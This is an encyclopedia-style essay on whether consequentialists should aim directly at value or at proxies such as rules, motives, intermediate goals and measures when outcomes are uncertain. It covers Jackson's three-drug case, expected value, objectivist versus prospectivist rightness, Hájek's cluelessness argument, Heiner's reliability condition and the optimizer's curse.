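# Should consequentialists aim at value itself or at proxies when outcomes are uncertain?

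## What it means to aim at value or at a proxy

Consequentialism is the family of moral views on which the rightness of acts, rules or motives depends on the value of outcomes. Consequentialists usually have to decide what to do without knowing what their acts will cause. For example, a health official who runs a district's clinics might ultimately care about how well the patients' lives go. The official could estimate, case by case, which treatment would add most to well-being. Other options are to follow fixed treatment rules, to act out of concern for whichever patient is in the room, or to try to cut waiting times and trust that patients who wait less fare better.

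An official who makes the case-by-case estimates aims at value directly. The rules, the concern and the shorter waits are proxies, which an agent follows or pursues in place of value because doing so should serve value. Whether consequentialists should aim at value directly or at proxies is a separate question from whether consequentialism is true.

### Value, promotion and right acts

Value here means whatever makes outcomes good for their own sake. The classical utilitarians, Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick, held that only pleasure is good in this way and only pain is bad. Later consequentialists have counted the satisfaction of desires instead, or added goods such as knowledge, friendship and fairness, as Walter Sinnott-Armstrong describes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism*.

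Act-consequentialists judge each act separately, and hold that an act is right if and only if nothing else the agent could have done would have had a better outcome. Eggleston (2014), in *Act utilitarianism*, explains the version of this view on which value is well-being. Suppose an agent can perform any of seven acts, and the worlds that would result are ranked by how much well-being they contain. If one world ranks highest, the act that leads to it is obligatory and the other six are wrong. If several tie for highest, the agent may perform any of the acts that lead to them. The ranking covers only the agent's own options, so the official does no wrong by failing to cure what no available treatment would cure. But it counts the well-being of everyone, at every time. Eggleston remarks that the exact moral value of acts performed more than two thousand years ago is still changing, because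 Plato's dialogues still please or annoy students.

Consequentialists think of right acts as promoting value, and *Direct Consequentialism, Unlimited* (Pettit, 2024) contrasts promoting a value with honouring it. For example, someone honours respect by showing it to the people they deal with, but promotes it by acting so that there is as much respect as possible overall, whoever shows it. When one disrespectful act would prevent several by other people, committing it would promote respect but not honour it.

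An agent who does not know what an act's outcome will be can still promote expected value. An act's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability given the act. In the textbook chapter *Types of Utilitarianism*, Chappell and colleagues compare a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives with a 50% chance of saving 150. The first option saves 100 lives in expectation and the second saves 75, so an agent who maximises expected value chooses the first.

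### The criterion and the procedure

By the 1960s critics had several arguments that nobody could live by act utilitarianism. Comparing the consequences of every option takes time, and a bystander who sits down to weigh the merits of rescuing a drowning man has in effect decided against rescue. Some critics also argued that, because calculating is itself an act, a consistent act utilitarian must first calculate whether to calculate, and before that whether to make *that* calculation, without end. Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, replied that such arguments confuse an account of what makes acts right with a procedure for making decisions. His paper is the standard modern statement of this distinction, which most consequentialists now rely on. The first is called a criterion of rightness, and it applies whether or not anyone uses it to decide. The second is called a decision procedure.

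The argument also appeared in Polish, in Bales (1973), *Czego należy oczekiwać od utylitaryzmu czynów?* ("What do we expect of act-utilitarianism?"). It uses an example from the American philosopher Richard Brandt, in which a Frenchman is living in England during the war. The government has asked households to save gas and electricity by heating their rooms to no more than 50°F, and he wonders whether to heat his to 70°F. An act utilitarian would tell him to do it if and only if it would contribute at least as much good as anything else he could do. If act utilitarianism is true, this answer is correct, but it doesn't help him decide, because he wants to identify the right act by some feature he can recognise now, with the information he has. Bales calls knowing what makes acts right and having a method for identifying them "logically independent", since a person can have the first without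 the second.

Act utilitarianism's criterion of right action does not require people to choose acts by estimating consequences. Bales lists other methods, some of them suggested by other philosophers, including leaving the choice to chance, always following the rules, playing a game of patience and consulting a horoscope. All are consistent with the criterion, but it still bears on the choice between them, since a method succeeds or fails by whether it leads people to the acts the criterion counts as right. Most of these methods would do that badly. Bales suggests only that act utilitarians consider which methods have proved useful in similar situations. He draws a comparison with scientific theories. A person in a burning building who stops to work out their body's mass, to learn whether a jump from the first floor would kill them, will die in the fire, but nobody concludes that Newton's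 laws are false or that they are no help in mastering the physical world.

So aiming directly at value, by estimating and comparing the consequences of each option, is one decision procedure among others. Consequentialists should judge it by its results, as they would a rule or a habit. Its description uses nearly the same words as the criterion, which makes it look like their natural method but doesn't give it special standing.

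The idea is older than 1971. Bentham did not expect anyone to work through his method for adding up pleasures and pains before every moral judgment. Sidgwick wrote that the end that supplies the criterion of rightness need not always be "the end at which we consciously aim". Pettit quotes the nineteenth-century legal philosopher John Austin, who denied that any sound utilitarian had ever wanted a lover to kiss "with an eye to a common weal".

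Ordinary pursuits have the same structure. Sinnott-Armstrong points out that the laws of physics govern the flight of a golf ball, but golfers do not calculate forces while they plan a shot. A good investment has a high total return, and the best way to get one may be to buy an index fund and stop picking stocks. In *Act utilitarianism*, Askell (2017) gives the case of a gun with a misaligned sight, where the shooter succeeds by hitting the target but has to aim two feet to the right to do so. She also constructs a moral theory on which an act can be right only if it does not result from deliberation about what is right. The theory is consistent, even though nobody could meet its standard by using it to deliberate.

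Chappell and colleagues know of no one who has ever defended using the utilitarian criterion as the procedure for all decisions, but positions short of that vary widely. Askell, for example, thinks that aiming directly at value may sometimes suit large decisions that people can make slowly, such as choosing a career or where to give money, and that simpler maxims suit nearly everything else.

### Four kinds of proxy

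Proxies differ in what the agent attends to and in how that relates to value. Rocchè describes the reasoning behind many of them in *The Authority of Law and Indirect Theories of Decision-Making*, which is that people should use a suboptimal procedure because it best achieves the theory's goals in the long run.

A rule is meant to promote value across the whole range of cases it covers. The official who follows the treatment rules expects them to do better overall than the official's own estimates would, even if they do not pick the best treatment for every patient. Mill held that people need not gather the evidence for such rules alone, because they can draw on the past experience of the human race, as Cummiskey notes in the International Encyclopedia of Ethics (2020). For act-consequentialists, such a rule is only a tool, and breaking it is not wrong in itself. Rule-consequentialists hold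 instead that an act is right if it accords with the rules whose general acceptance would have the best consequences. George Berkeley held something close to this in 1712. He thought that the good of mankind should guide the framing of rules, but that "our practice must be always shaped immediately by the rule", a line quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003).

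Commitments and motives affect outcomes through the person who has them. An official moved by concern for a patient may notice more and win more trust than one moved by the district's total, and that concern may do good over a whole career even if it sometimes leads to a worse choice. The best-known account of this kind is Railton's *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* (1984). His sophisticated consequentialist often acts for other reasons but would change course if that way of living did not serve the good. *Indirect consequentialism, friendship, and the problem of alienation* (Cocking and Oakley, 1995) describes the view as one in which the consequentialist standard regulates a friendship without being the agent's motive or purpose within it.

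An intermediate goal is a state of the world that should cause something valuable later. For example, if doctors see patients sooner, the patients get treatment sooner and spend less time in pain. The agent still estimates consequences, but only as far as the goal, not all the way to well-being. Such goals can be very large. Some utilitarians give priority to reducing existential risks, which threaten to destroy the value of the whole future, because so much well-being may lie ahead.

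A measure is a quantity that the agent can observe and that tends to change as value changes. An example is the average number of days between referral and treatment. A clerk could lower the recorded average without shortening anyone's wait, so this measure is different from the goal of shorter waits, though the two are easy to confuse. A reader's comment on Askell's essay mentions another measure that many donors use, the share of a charity's money spent on overheads. Measures are useful mostly because people can see them, compare them across cases and hold each other to them, none of which is easy with well-being.

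These kinds of proxy can be combined in practice. The official might adopt a rule of treating the longest-waiting patient first to lower the average wait, and want a lower average wait so that people get treated sooner. The official then needs one reason to expect the rule to lower the average and another to expect a lower average to mean that people are treated sooner.

### Rightness, deciding and caring

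Bales distinguished what makes an act right from how to decide what to do. A third question is what to care about, and a consequentialist can consistently give a different answer to each. The official might hold that the right treatment is the one with the best outcome, choose treatments by the rules, and care about each patient for the patient's own sake.

The classical utilitarians judged motives much as they judged acts. Bentham held that motives are good or bad only because of their effects. Sidgwick inferred that if people bring about more happiness when they frequently act from motives other than universal benevolence, then those other motives are preferable on utilitarian grounds. Adams (1976), in *Motive Utilitarianism*, distinguishes judging motives by their effects from the view that a perfectly motivated person has one all-controlling desire, to maximise utility. Like any other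 motive, a desire to maximise utility might turn out to be good or bad, depending on the effects of having it.

Ord (2008), in *How to be a consequentialist about everything*, extends the same treatment to decision procedures, institutions and much else. This general position is called global consequentialism. In Thornley's expected-value formulation, a set of motives is right for a person to have if and only if having it has at least as much expected value as having any other set. Ord adds that such assessments depend on the role in question, so the best motives for a person to have may not be the best for that person to aspire to or to instil in someone else. Rules likewise have consequences only when people accept, teach, mock or break them. The consequences of a waiting-time target that the official keeps private therefore need to be studied separately from those of the same target posted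 on every clinic door.

The question "What should one care about?" is also ambiguous. It can mean which concerns would do the most good, or which concerns are admirable. Chappell and colleagues imagine a person who unknowingly but reliably brings about the opposite of whatever they intend. It would be unfortunate if this person sincerely aimed at the general good, and other people should stop them from doing so if they can, but the intention might still be admirable.

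### What the agent is unsure of

An agent can be unsure what will happen, what is good, or how far to trust their own judgment and resolve.

The most familiar kind of uncertainty is about outcomes. In an example from Sinnott-Armstrong, Alice buys a runaway teenager a bus ticket home, with every reason to think it will help, but the bus crashes and kills the teenager. More distant effects are even harder to foresee, and objective consequentialists have to count long-term consequences too, "perhaps until the end of history" (Hájek 2024, *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*).

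People can be uncertain about value even when they know the facts. The official may know that a drug adds two years of life and dulls the patient's mind, but not whether the patient is better off with it. In his version of consequentialism, Pettit treats uncertainty about facts and uncertainty about value differently. He judges agents by the consequences they could rationally expect, but he evaluates those consequences by what is in fact good, not by what the agents believe is good.

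An agent's own reliability can be one of the uncertain parts of a situation. In Pettit's example, someone is asked to review a book that deserves a review. The best course open to them over time is to accept and write the review, but if they have a poor record of finishing reviews, the better choice today may be to decline. Other people doubt their estimates more than their follow-through, because they suspect that their calculations favour what they already wanted to do.

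The dispute over whether to aim at value directly or at proxies is mainly about uncertainty over outcomes. Doubts about value and about oneself matter mostly because they change what an agent can sensibly do when outcomes are unclear.

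## How direct aiming deals with uncertainty

When someone doesn't know what the available acts will cause, aiming directly at value could mean trying to do the act that will in fact turn out best, or choosing the act with the highest expected value. These two aims can lead to very different choices.

Suppose an act *a* has *n* possible outcomes, O₁ to Oₙ. Its expected value is

EV(a) = P(O₁ | a) × V(O₁) + P(O₂ | a) × V(O₂) + … + P(Oₙ | a) × V(Oₙ)

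where V(O₁) is the value of the first outcome and P(O₁ | a) is its probability given the act. The probabilities for each act add up to 1. Decision theorists disagree about how to read "given the act". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* contrasts evidential decision theory, which uses ordinary conditional probability, with causal decision theory, which doesn't. The two agree in the cases below.

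### Three drugs and ten miners

The philosopher Frank Jackson published the best-known test case in 1991. Jill, a doctor, has a patient, John, with a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug A will relieve it without curing it. Of drugs B and C, one will cure John completely and the other will kill him, and Jill has no way to tell which is which. If relief has a value of 80, a complete cure 100 and death −1,000, and Jill thinks B and C are equally likely to be the cure, the expected values are as follows.

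| Drug | Value if B is the cure | Value if C is the cure | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| B | 100 | −1,000 | −450 |
| C | −1,000 | 100 | −450 |

For drug B the sum is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−1,000) = −450. Nearly everyone who discusses the case thinks Jill should prescribe A, even though A is certainly not the best of the three.

Trying to do the act that will in fact be best is therefore a bad guide. Drug A has no chance of being best, while B and C each have a 50% chance, so a doctor who followed this guide would risk John's life for slightly better skin. Choosing the act *most likely* to be best leads to the same choice. Both methods ignore how bad the outcome will be if the act turns out not to be best. On the values above, Jill would need to be more than 98% sure that B was the cure before it was worth prescribing.

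A 1980 book by Donald Regan contains a forerunner of Jackson's case, and Parfit's *What We Together Do* (1988) gives another version. Floodwater is rising around ten trapped miners, who are all in one of two shafts, each equally likely. Closing one floodgate saves all ten if they are in the first shaft and none if they are in the second. Closing another does the reverse, and closing a third saves nine wherever they are. Closing either of the first two gates saves an expected five miners, so the rescuers should close the third, even though they know that closing one of the others would save all ten.

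Sometimes the uncertainty is about what another person will do. In a case of Regan's, two people who cannot communicate each choose option 1 or option 2. The result is best if both choose 2, second-best if both choose 1, and bad if they choose differently. If both choose 1, each has done the best thing possible given the other's choice and so has acted rightly by the act-consequentialist criterion, but together they have missed the best result. Regan thought consequentialists needed a new theory to handle this. Parfit replied that people who decide by expected value don't have this problem, because each can predict that the other will go for the best result and should therefore do the same.

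Parfit's own variant has a less obvious answer. Two rescuers will save ten people if both choose option 2 or both choose option 3, nine if both choose option 1, and nobody if their choices differ. Options 2 and 3 look alike, so neither rescuer can guess which of them the other would pick. Option 1 stands out because it is the only one that would save nine, so both should choose it.

### Three accounts of rightness

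Consequentialists disagree about whether Jill does the *right* thing when she prescribes drug A. *Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness* (Mason 2013) sets out the main positions. Objectivists hold that the right act is the one that would actually have the best consequences, so prescribing A is wrong. Prospectivists hold that the right act is the one it would be rational to choose given the unavoidable limits on what the agent knows, which is usually the act with the highest expected value. Subjectivists think rightness depends on what the agent actually believes.

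Suppose Jill has carelessly misread the literature and is convinced that B is harmless. A subjectivist would say she acts rightly if she prescribes B. A prospectivist would say she should still prescribe A, because a reasonable doctor would have seen the danger. An objectivist would say that whether she acts rightly in prescribing B depends on what it actually does to John.

Subjectivism has odd consequences. Mason cites the philosopher Michael Zimmerman, who points out that on this view people could always discover their obligations by introspection, and that even Hitler would have acted rightly if he believed he did. Subjectivism's advice to do what one thinks is right is also little help to people who are unsure what is right.

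Mason defends a moderate prospectivism, on which the standard is what a reasonable agent, not a perfectly rational one, would believe and choose. She doesn't defend it by claiming that people can always follow it. If Jill knows that a more reasonable doctor could work out from the same evidence which of two drugs is lethal, but she can't, then she knows that the safe third drug is not prospectively best. She still shouldn't gamble on either of the other two. So prospectivism faces a version of Jackson's problem, as the philosopher Holly Smith pointed out.

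Mason argues instead from what consequentialists care about. A tennis player can choose a strategy that will win many points but lose the match, or gamble on one of two others, one of which will win the match and the other lose it badly. If only winning matters, she should gamble. Mason calls the moral equivalent of this attitude "bestness fetishism", the view that anything short of the best outcome is worthless. Consequentialists, by contrast, care about how much good there is, and a partly cured patient is much better off than a dead one. Similarly, a company that wanted as much profit as possible wouldn't program its investment software to chase the largest possible gain whatever the risk. Mason concludes that if goodness comes in amounts, a standard of rightness based on it should take risk into account.

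Objectivists can reply that "ought" has more than one sense. In the sense used in advice, Jill ought to do what makes sense for someone in her position, which is to give John drug A, while in the sense that refers to the best act, she ought to give him the drug that will cure him. The utilitarian J. J. C. Smart similarly distinguished the right act, which in fact has the best results, from the rational act, which is the best choice given the evidence. Parfit also keeps both notions. He calls objective rightness the theory's "ideal" but gives it little practical importance, and he thinks blame depends on what the agent had reason to believe. Hitler's parents, for example, acted wrongly in the objective sense when they had him, but nobody should blame them for it.

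Advice can also seem to favour objectivism, which Graham (2021) tentatively defends in *Subjective versus Objective Moral Wrongness*. In an earlier article, he imagined a person who has promised to turn on a light at 6 p.m. and has every reason to think it isn't yet six. A friend who knows the time says the person is obliged to turn on the light. Graham thinks the friend speaks truly, which would mean that the obligation doesn't depend on the person's own evidence. Mason thinks the friend is in effect reporting evidence. If a well-informed colleague told Jill to prescribe B, Jill would ask what the colleague knew rather than call the advice false or simply obey it.

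Graham accepts that Jill ought to prescribe A, but says that doing so is still wrong and that people should sometimes do a lesser wrong to avoid risking a greater one. Mason objects that Jill can't weigh such risks without knowing how much worse one wrong is than another. Once Graham's view includes these amounts, it leads to the same acts as prospectivism and differs only in how it describes them.

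Another objection to objectivism relies on the principle that people can do whatever they ought to do. *Is Objective Consequentialism Compatible with the Principle that "Ought" Implies "Can"?* (Andrić 2016) discusses Frances Howard-Snyder's argument that people sometimes cannot do what would have the best consequences. But Jill *can* hand over the curative drug, in the sense that nothing physically stops her. As Mason says, anyone who wants a stronger sense of "can" has to argue for it.

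This dispute matters less for deciding what to do than it may seem from the labels. An objectivist who accepts the "ought" of advice will recommend the same act to Jill as a prospectivist. They disagree about whether to call that act right, so their dispute is more about the criterion of rightness than the decision procedure.

### Is expected value a proxy?

In one way, expected value looks like a stand-in for actual value. John will be relieved, cured or dead, and none of these outcomes has a value of −450. Jill attends to expected value only because she doesn't know what will happen. If a free and harmless test could identify the cure, she should run it and disregard the earlier figures, since she could then expect a result worth 100 instead of 80. The philosopher Julia Driver argues along these lines that what Jill ought to do given her uncertainty still depends in some way on what is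 objectively best.

The opposite answer is that maximising expected value is how an agent aims directly at value when outcomes are uncertain. Mason replies to Driver that more information would be better only because it would lead to more goodness, which prospectivists already care about. Besides value, the formula contains only probabilities, which describe the agent's uncertainty and don't add another goal.

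This second answer is better. A rule or a target is a proxy because an agent can knowingly serve it at the expense of value. A health official, for example, can cut waiting times while knowing that patients will be worse off as a result. But nobody can choose the act with the higher expected value while expecting it, on the same probabilities, to do less good. An agent's *estimate* of expected value is different from expected value itself, because the estimate may be mistaken in ways that a fixed rule would avoid.

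It is harder to show that an agent who cares about value must maximise its expectation. One argument is that doing so tends to produce more value in the long run. If a thousand doctors faced Jill's choice independently and all chose drug A, the total value would be 80,000. If they all took the gamble, about 500 patients would die and the total would be around −450,000. But this doesn't settle what someone should do when they face a choice only once.

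The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes a more general argument, which uses representation theorems. These theorems start from conditions that permissible choices must meet. One condition, the sure-thing principle, concerns an event that the agent cannot influence. If the agent ought to choose *a* supposing that the event happens, and also supposing that it doesn't, then the agent ought to choose *a*. Another condition is that only the possible outcomes and their probabilities matter. Given these and several more conditions, outcomes can be assigned numbers, called utilities, so that the permissible acts are exactly those with the highest expected utility.

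However, utility in this sense need not equal value, so an outcome twice as good need not have twice the utility. For example, a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives has a higher expected value than a 50% chance of saving 150. But if utility is the square root of the number of lives saved, the second option has the higher expected utility, about 6.1 compared with 3.2. Both ways of choosing can satisfy the theorem's conditions, so an agent needs a further reason to be neutral about risk. Some consequentialists also reject the sure-thing principle because they want to allow stronger kinds of caution. Consequentialists who disagree about risk in these ways can still agree about Jill's case.

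### Can anyone calculate it?

Many utilitarians turned to expected value because critics complained that nobody can know which act will have the best results. Feldman (2006), in *Actual Utility, the Objection from Impracticality, and the Move to Expected Utility*, argues that this move makes the problem worse. To use the formula, an agent has to list the available acts and every possible outcome of each, then assign each outcome a value and a probability given the act. The agent then multiplies each value by its probability, adds up the results for each act, and performs an act with the highest total.

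Feldman imagines a real doctor in Jill's position attempting this. She would have far more than three options. Feldman found a website listing at least 24,000 drugs available on prescription in the United States, and the doctor could prescribe any of them, in various doses and combinations. Pairs alone would give her about 288 million options.

Outcomes are no easier to list. Feldman takes an outcome to be a complete way the world might go. In one, John loses his pills, takes a different painkiller, feels well enough by morning to be affectionate towards his wife, and fathers a child who grows up to be as bad as Hitler. The doctor cannot rule this out, and she has no number in mind for its value or probability. Even if she had such numbers for every outcome, her patient would die before she could finish the calculation.

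The natural reply is that rough estimates are enough. Smart granted that people often cannot assign numerical probabilities, but pointed out that they manage with approximate probabilities in pursuing their own interests, and thought they could do the same in ethics. The philosopher Elizabeth Harman suggested that someone might be able to see which option has the highest expected value without calculating it. Feldman doubts that anyone but a mathematical savant could do this by looking at a long list of numbers. He also asks why, if guesswork is acceptable, utilitarians shouldn't just guess which act will *actually* have the best results.

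But guessing which act is best differs from estimating expected value. A doctor who guesses which drug will have the best results prescribes B or C, while one who estimates expected value, even very roughly, prescribes A. Suppose a partial cure is worth 80, a full cure is worth 100, and B and C are equally likely to be the cure. A then has the higher expected value as long as death is worth less than 60, so the doctor doesn't need to know whether death is worth −100 or −1,000.

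Comparing two quantities is often easier than estimating either one. Hájek observes that people know a drive across a city will probably be shorter if they leave after the rush hour, without knowing how long it will take at either time. It is less clear whether anyone can make even rough comparisons about the far future.

An agent making a rough estimate can consider only some of the possible outcomes, and the verdict may depend on which ones she chooses. The philosopher Christopher Jay objects that an arbitrary choice about what to investigate could then determine whether an act is permissible. *Reply to Jay on Subjective Consequentialism and Deontic Variance* (2022) answers that the variation is harmless, and may result from the best strategy available to people with limited powers of thought. That seems right where the neglected outcomes are minor or unlikely, but a patient could be seriously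 harmed if a doctor never considers an allergy.

Feldman's argument succeeds against the claim that expected value makes utilitarianism practical on its own. He allows that a doctor with a few treatments to choose from, published success rates and plenty of time might sensibly calculate expected value. In other situations, he thinks people can avoid blame by asking an expert, following conventional morality or even tossing a coin. His argument is weaker against Mason's prospectivism, because she never claimed that everyone could apply it.

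### Acts that nobody performs

Feldman sets aside a different reason for preferring expected value, which is that there may be no fact about what an unperformed act would have led to. This is central to Hájek's case against objective consequentialism. Suppose someone helps an old lady across the street instead of going to the pub. An objectivist must compare the consequences of helping her with those the pub visit *would* have had, since it never happened and so has no consequences. Hájek argues that there is usually no truth about what those would have been, at least over the long run.

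Suppose the world contains real chance, and someone would have tossed a coin after the visit. It is neither true that the coin would have landed heads nor true that it would have landed tails. The same problem arises for later events, such as who meets whom and which children are conceived, because they depend on further chances.

Determinism does little to solve the problem, because a person could go to the pub in countless slightly different ways. Arriving a thousandth of a second earlier might change which children are born, and eventually lead to a much better or worse world. Since there is no fact about exactly how the person would have gone, it is also indeterminate whether going would have been better or worse than helping.

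Suppose, though, that each exact way of going to the pub does have a definite future. God reveals that arriving 17 milliseconds after a certain second would lead to a world full of saints and geniuses, while arriving at 18 milliseconds would lead to one full of tyrants. The person now knows what would be best but can't do it, because nobody can time their steps so finely. Hájek calls this lack of control clumsiness, and it would remain even if people had complete knowledge. The objectivist therefore faces a dilemma, because a person can choose to go to the pub at around six, which has no single future, but can't choose to go at an exact millisecond, which may have one.

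Some philosophers hold that for any act there is a complete course of history that would have followed, even if nobody can know what it is. Hájek calls this view counterfactism. An objectivist who accepts it can escape the dilemma, since even "going to the pub" would then have a single future. Predictions lend the view some support, since "This coin will land heads" may be true now even though the toss is a matter of chance. Hájek replies that a prediction about a coin comes true or false when the coin lands, but a toss that never happens has no such moment, so it is mysterious what could make a claim about its result true. Counterfactists have to treat a vast number of such facts as basic features of the world, which is a serious drawback, though some able philosophers are willing to accept it.

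Hájek gives another example, this one without distant effects, in which a psychopath considers wiring up a doomsday device that will go off if a fair coin lands heads. It is not true that billions of people would die if he did it, because the coin might land tails. A consequentialist who counts only what *would* happen therefore can't properly explain what is wrong with the act. Using expected value solves this problem, because a 50% chance of killing billions is terrible whichever way the coin would land.

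Hájek proposes that consequentialists drop these claims and weight outcomes by their probabilities given each act. An act that nobody performs has no consequences, but there can still be a probability of tyrants given that someone goes to the pub. A difference of a few milliseconds hardly changes that probability, so clumsiness no longer matters.

The probabilities could be objective chances, which are features of the physical world, or they could reflect the agent's beliefs or evidence. Hájek considers both versions promising, but only the second leads Jill to the right choice. If the chemistry of drug B already settles that it will cure John, the chance of a cure given B is close to 1, and B has an expected value of nearly 100. Jill would again have a standard that picks out a drug she can't identify.

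Feldman examines a proposal by Graham Oddie and Peter Menzies that keeps objective chances as the ideal but has agents average over the chances they think possible. Jill is 50% confident that drug B is certain to cure and 50% confident that it is certain to kill. Her average chance of a cure is therefore 0.5, so the expected value of B is again −450 and she prescribes drug A.

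## When a fixed rule does better than case-by-case estimates

An agent who aims directly at value has to act on estimates of expected value, which may be wrong. If the errors are frequent or harmful enough, the agent will do more good by following a fixed rule. Utilitarians have made versions of this argument since the nineteenth century, and economists and statisticians have since worked out more exactly when it holds.

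### Mill, Moore and Hare

In *Utilitarianism* (1861), Mill compared moral rules, which he called secondary principles, to the nautical almanac. Sailors don't calculate the positions of the stars at sea, because astronomers have already done it, but navigation still rests on astronomy. Likewise, people can begin life with most everyday questions of right and wrong already settled. Mill thought they could keep improving these rules indefinitely, and that they needed to appeal to utility itself only when the rules conflict. For example, a health official who has promised someone an appointment can just keep the promise, unless a sicker patient needs the same slot, in which case the official has to weigh the consequences directly.

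G. E. Moore took a stricter view in *Principia Ethica* (1903). He accepted that breaking even a very useful rule would sometimes do more good. But he thought that a person who believes they have found such a case is probably wrong. Since "we can never know which those cases are", he concluded that people should never break the rule. One reason he gave is that people who are tempted to break a rule usually want what they would gain by breaking it, which distorts their judgment. Another is that even a justified exception sets an example that others follow when breaking the rule isn't justified. Moore applied this argument only to rules that are generally useful and generally practised. Where no such rule exists, he told people to consider the value of the effects directly.

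The philosopher R. M. Hare allowed more exceptions. In *Moral Thinking* (1981) he distinguished an intuitive level of moral thinking, at which people apply simple principles they have learned, from a critical level, at which they work out what would be best. He imagined an "archangel" with superhuman knowledge and powers of thought and no human weaknesses, which can work out the right act in any situation and so needs no principles. At the other extreme is a "prole", who cannot think critically and depends on principles simple enough to memorise and apply quickly. Real people have something of both. Hare thought they should usually follow their principles, and think critically when two principles conflict, when a case is highly unusual, or when they are deciding which principles to adopt.

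These arguments are about how to decide, and showing that rules also determine which acts are right would require a further argument. They also conflate several reasons for having rules, even though those reasons apply in different circumstances.

A fixed rule can do better partly because it is faster to apply. An official who needed two hours of study to find the ideal treatment for each patient would see about four patients a day. A quick rule might do more good by letting the official treat more patients, even if the official's own estimates were perfect and the rule's results were slightly worse for each patient.

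A treatment rule can improve a doctor's decisions even when the doctor has unlimited time to think, because it can draw on evidence from thousands of past cases, including rare side effects that the doctor may never have seen. But the doctor may know things that the rule's writers did not, such as that a particular patient never remembers to take evening pills.

Bias pushes an agent's errors in the same direction. If the official helped to develop a treatment, they will probably overrate it, and more time to think may only help them find more arguments for it. A rule that someone else wrote, or that the official adopted before having a stake in the matter, limits the effect of this bias.

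The last reason is coordination, which would matter even to well-informed and unbiased people. For example, Parfit's two rescuers could save all ten people instead of nine if they already had a rule to choose the lower-numbered of two equally good options. Promises are useful for a similar reason, because people can plan around them.

### When exceptions pay

Moore compared the probability that a rule is right with the probability that a person is right to break it, but he left out how much is at stake in each case. The economist Ronald Heiner included both the probabilities and the stakes in what he called the reliability condition. Under this condition, allowing an action is worthwhile only if the expected gain from taking it in the right circumstances exceeds the expected loss from taking it in the wrong ones. In *The Origin of Predictable Behavior*, Heiner (1983) argued that people behave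 regularly enough for economists to predict because they can't reliably tell when a more flexible response would help.

The condition is easy to derive for exceptions to a rule. Suppose that breaking the rule would do more good in a proportion *p* of cases. In those cases the agent breaks it with probability *r*, and gains *g* compared with following it. In the remaining cases, a proportion 1 − *p*, the agent mistakenly breaks the rule with probability *w* and loses *l*. Allowing exceptions therefore does more good on average than always following the rule if

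p × r × g > (1 − p) × w × l

Suppose the official normally treats the longest-waiting patient first, but considers making exceptions for patients who seem especially ill. An exception would do more good in 5% of cases. The official notices 90% of these, and wrongly makes an exception in 10% of the others. Each good exception gains 10 units of value and each bad one loses 10. On average, good exceptions gain 0.05 × 0.9 × 10 = 0.45 units per case and bad ones lose 0.95 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.95, so the official should always follow the queue.

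In 1,000 cases, an exception would help in only 50 and do harm in the other 950. The official judges 90% of each kind correctly, and so makes 45 good exceptions and 95 bad ones, for a net loss of 500 units.

A more careful official could do better by making exceptions. With the other figures unchanged, *w* has to fall below about 0.047, meaning that the official wrongly breaks the rule in fewer than one in 21 of the ordinary cases. If *w* is 0.03, exceptions bring an average net gain of 0.165 units per case, before counting the time spent checking every case. The official should still follow the queue if the loss from that time is more than 0.165 units per case.

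Higher stakes can also justify exceptions. If *w* stays at 0.1 but a good exception gains more than about 21 units while a bad one still loses 10, allowing exceptions is better. So even if people are usually wrong when they think they have found an exception, Moore's conclusion that they should never break a generally useful rule follows only if rare good exceptions don't gain much more than bad ones lose.

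The condition also applies separately to each kind of exception. Someone with crushing chest pain is easy to recognise and has a lot to gain from immediate treatment, so the official can write this exception into the rule while refusing to consider vaguer ones. Heiner's account predicts this pattern, since people leave out responses that would help only in rare circumstances they can't reliably identify, and they keep fewer responses as their uncertainty grows.

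Someone who favours direct aiming can accept all of this. An official who knows the figures in the first example knows that a patient who seems to be an exception has only a 45 in 140 chance, or about 32%, of being one. Letting the patient jump the queue therefore has an expected value of about 0.32 × 10 − 0.68 × 10, or −3.6 units, so an official who maximises expected value will keep to the queue order. A fixed rule does better only if the official overrates their own judgment, can't discount it properly under pressure, or would spend too long doing so. Coordination is a separate reason to follow a rule, since a rule that other people rely on can be worth following even when the official's judgment is excellent.

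### Why the best-looking option disappoints

Unreliable estimates also mislead an agent who compares many options and picks the one that looks best. The estimate for that option is probably too high, even if errors in either direction are equally likely. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in a 2006 paper, and Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) sets out an example from that paper.

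Suppose several options all have a true value of 0, and the agent's estimate of each contains an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but an agent who chooses the option with the highest estimate will tend to overestimate its value. The average overestimate is 0.56 with two options, 0.85 with three and 1.54 with ten.

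The general proof starts from the fact that the chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the option that is really best. The best option's estimate is right on average, and its true value is at least as high as the chosen option's. So, on average, the chosen option's estimate is at least as high as its true value.

The effect is smaller when the options differ in true value. If three options have true values of −1, 0 and 1, the agent picks the best one 73% of the time, and the average overestimate is 0.54. The 2006 paper gave this overestimate as 0.22 because of a simulation error, which *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) fixed. If the true values are −3, 0 and 3, the overestimate is only 0.07. Errors that the estimates share also matter less, because they raise or lower all the estimates together.

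The optimizer's curse is that an agent expects too much from the option it picks and so tends to be disappointed, but that option may still be the best one available. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, makes this point about decisions in general. If ten options are equally good and their estimates are equally reliable, the agent loses nothing by picking the one that looks best.

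Choosing the option with the highest estimate can go wrong when some estimates are less reliable than others. A reader of the blog post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example with ten boxes of gold coins. One box contains 50 coins and is correctly labeled. The other nine contain 45 coins each, but each label is off by the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die. In the reader's trial, these nine labels ranged from 36 to 60, so someone who chose the box marked 60 would get 45 coins instead of 50.

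Smith and Winkler proposed a remedy, which is to combine each estimate with a prior, meaning what the agent would have expected of an option of this kind before estimating its value. If the prior and the errors are both normally distributed, the adjusted estimate is

prior mean + [prior variance ÷ (prior variance + error variance)] × (estimate − prior mean)

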